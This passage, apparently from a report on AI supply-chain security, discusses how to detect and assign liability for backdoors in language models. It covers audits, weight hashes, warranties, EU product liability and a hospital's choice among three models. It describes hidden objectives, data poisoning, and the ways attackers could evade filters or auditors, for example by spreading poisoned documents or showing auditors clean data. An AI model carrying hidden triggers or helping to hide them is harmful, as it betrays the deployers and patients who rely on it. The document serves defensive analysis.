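In 2025, Marks and co-authors tested how much the extra access matters. They trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access and did not find it. The result is suggestive at best because there were only four teams. The objective also affected the model's answers to many ordinary prompts, so the teams had much more to notice than they would with a backdoor that has a precise trigger.

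An auditor inside the supplier could see several things that a deployer with the weights cannot:

- the training documents with their sources and the dates on which the supplier collected them
- the examples used in fine-tuning, including any bought from other companies
- copies of the model saved during training, which would show when a suspicious behaviour first appeared
- the random seeds, and records of who changed the data, the program or the weights

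Knowing each document's source and date could make a filter far more useful. The filter in the earlier example raised about 260,000 false alarms, far too many to read. But if 200 of the flagged documents came from accounts opened in the same week, those 200 would stand out. An attacker who knew this would spread the documents over more sites and a longer time, which would make the attack slower and more expensive.

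Audits look most promising for a backdoor planted by a dishonest employee. Management doesn't know about it and has good reason to cooperate, and the records of who changed what are the evidence the auditor needs. Attacker A, a supplier that planted the backdoor as company policy, is much harder to audit because it decides which records the auditor sees and can prepare a clean dataset for the visit. The auditor could catch this by rerunning parts of the training from the saved copies, or by asking for a proof of training if one existed. If the supplier pays the auditor and can choose another next year, the auditor has a reason not to press too hard.

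Deployers also need to know that the auditor examined the model they are using. For an open-weight model, the auditor can publish a hash of the weights it examined, and a deployer can check its own copy against that hash within minutes. This check also rules out any copy that attacker C has altered. Help Net Security notes that an outside evaluator of an API currently can't confirm that the supplier serves the model it tested. FlashProve's commitment would solve this if the auditor checked the commitment against the weights it had examined.

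It is hard to tell from public records how often auditors get this kind of access. In the 2025 transparency index, the eight companies that scored zero on data properties got no credit for giving any third party access to their training data.

### Making the supplier pay

A deployer that can't find out whether a model has a hidden trigger can try to make the supplier agree to pay for any losses a trigger causes. That agreement also gives the supplier, which knows more about the model and can check it more easily, a reason to look for triggers.

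A warranty that the supplier planted no backdoor doesn't cover attacker B's work. A broader warranty, that the model contains no backdoor, whoever planted it, would cover that work and encourage the supplier to filter its data before training, when discarding suspicious text takes little effort. But the deployer would still have to prove that a behaviour was planted, which nobody has managed for DeepSeek's insecure code or Qwen's attempted upload. A warranty that covers a specified harm, whatever its cause, would serve the deployer better. For instance, the supplier could agree to pay whenever the model sends data to an address that the deployer hasn't approved.

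Whether this would deter attacker A depends on the chance of being caught. If a supplier expects to gain G from a backdoor, and has a probability p of having to pay damages L, the threat works only if

p · L > G.

Suppose the company in the bank's story expects to make $2 million from selling approvals and thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught. The damages would have to exceed $20 million to deter it. If the contract capped them at a year's fees of $300,000, the expected cost would be $30,000, which the company could treat as a business expense. Criminal penalties and lost customers would add to that cost, but the contract itself might do little to deter the company.

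A deployer with a claim also needs an identifiable party to pay it. Attacker B is usually unknown, and so is an attacker C with an anonymous account. Cisco argues that a publisher's home country is a poor guide to a model's technical origin but still matters for jurisdiction and accountability. It may be very hard to enforce a judgment against a supplier abroad.

Models that are free to download usually come without a warranty. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo 3, provides the work "as is" and disclaims warranties. Other publishers write their own licences, and Legal 500 warns that companies must read these carefully to understand their compliance and liability. Reliable figures on how many AI contracts include a warranty against backdoors are hard to find, so it isn't clear whether deployers ask for one or what suppliers charge for it.

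Legislation can create liability where a contract doesn't. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or certain other losses from a defective product can claim against its manufacturer. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective. This could matter more than the damages, because it gives the party with the training records a reason to disclose them. But the claim belongs to the injured person, not the business that used the model, and the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

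### A hospital chooses a model

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to read referral letters and mark each one urgent or routine. A backdoor could let someone sell faster appointments by adding a trigger phrase to a letter. The hospital is considering three models: a closed model used through an API, an open-weight model signed by a well-known company, and an anonymous fine-tune of an unnamed base model. The fine-tune scores best on the hospital's own test letters.

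| Doubt | Closed API | Signed open-weight model | Anonymous fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the model its maker released? | Unknown, unless the supplier offers proofs for its replies | Yes, if the signature is valid | Unknown maker; weight comparison may identify the base model |
| Will it be the same model next month? | Unknown without such proofs | Yes, the hospital keeps the file | Yes, the hospital keeps the file |
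| Did an outsider poison the training data? | An auditor could look | An auditor could look, or anyone if the data are public | Nobody can examine the fine-tuning data |
| Did the maker plant a backdoor? | An audit and a warranty reduce the risk | The hospital can also scan the weights | A scan is possible; an audit isn't |
| Who pays if it goes wrong? | The supplier, within the contract's limits | Usually the hospital, unless a vendor sells it with a warranty | The hospital |

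The fine-tune's better score doesn't settle any of these doubts. Cisco's kit might show that the base was, say, a Qwen model, but the hospital would still have no maker to question and nobody to sue. Under the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance, the hospital would have to record the file's integrity as an open risk, and it is hard to see what could later resolve that risk.

The choice between the other two depends partly on what the hospital can do for itself. With the API, patients' letters leave the hospital, but the supplier often provides guardrails and security monitoring. Help Net Security notes that open-weight models often come as bare files, so the hospital would have to supply these controls. A large hospital group might manage that, but a small clinic probably couldn't. An API contract with a warranty and a right to audit might be safer for the clinic, even though it would learn less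 about the model.

If the hospital has the staff, it could get most of the fine-tune's advantage by downloading the signed model and fine-tuning it on its own past letters. It would then know exactly what the last stage of training contained. It should test the fine-tuned model as well as the download, because fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor. The model could also still contain a backdoor that the original supplier planted or unknowingly absorbed from the web. A valid signature would not rule that out, so the hospital would be relying on the supplier's honesty, its filters and whatever an auditor had been able to see.
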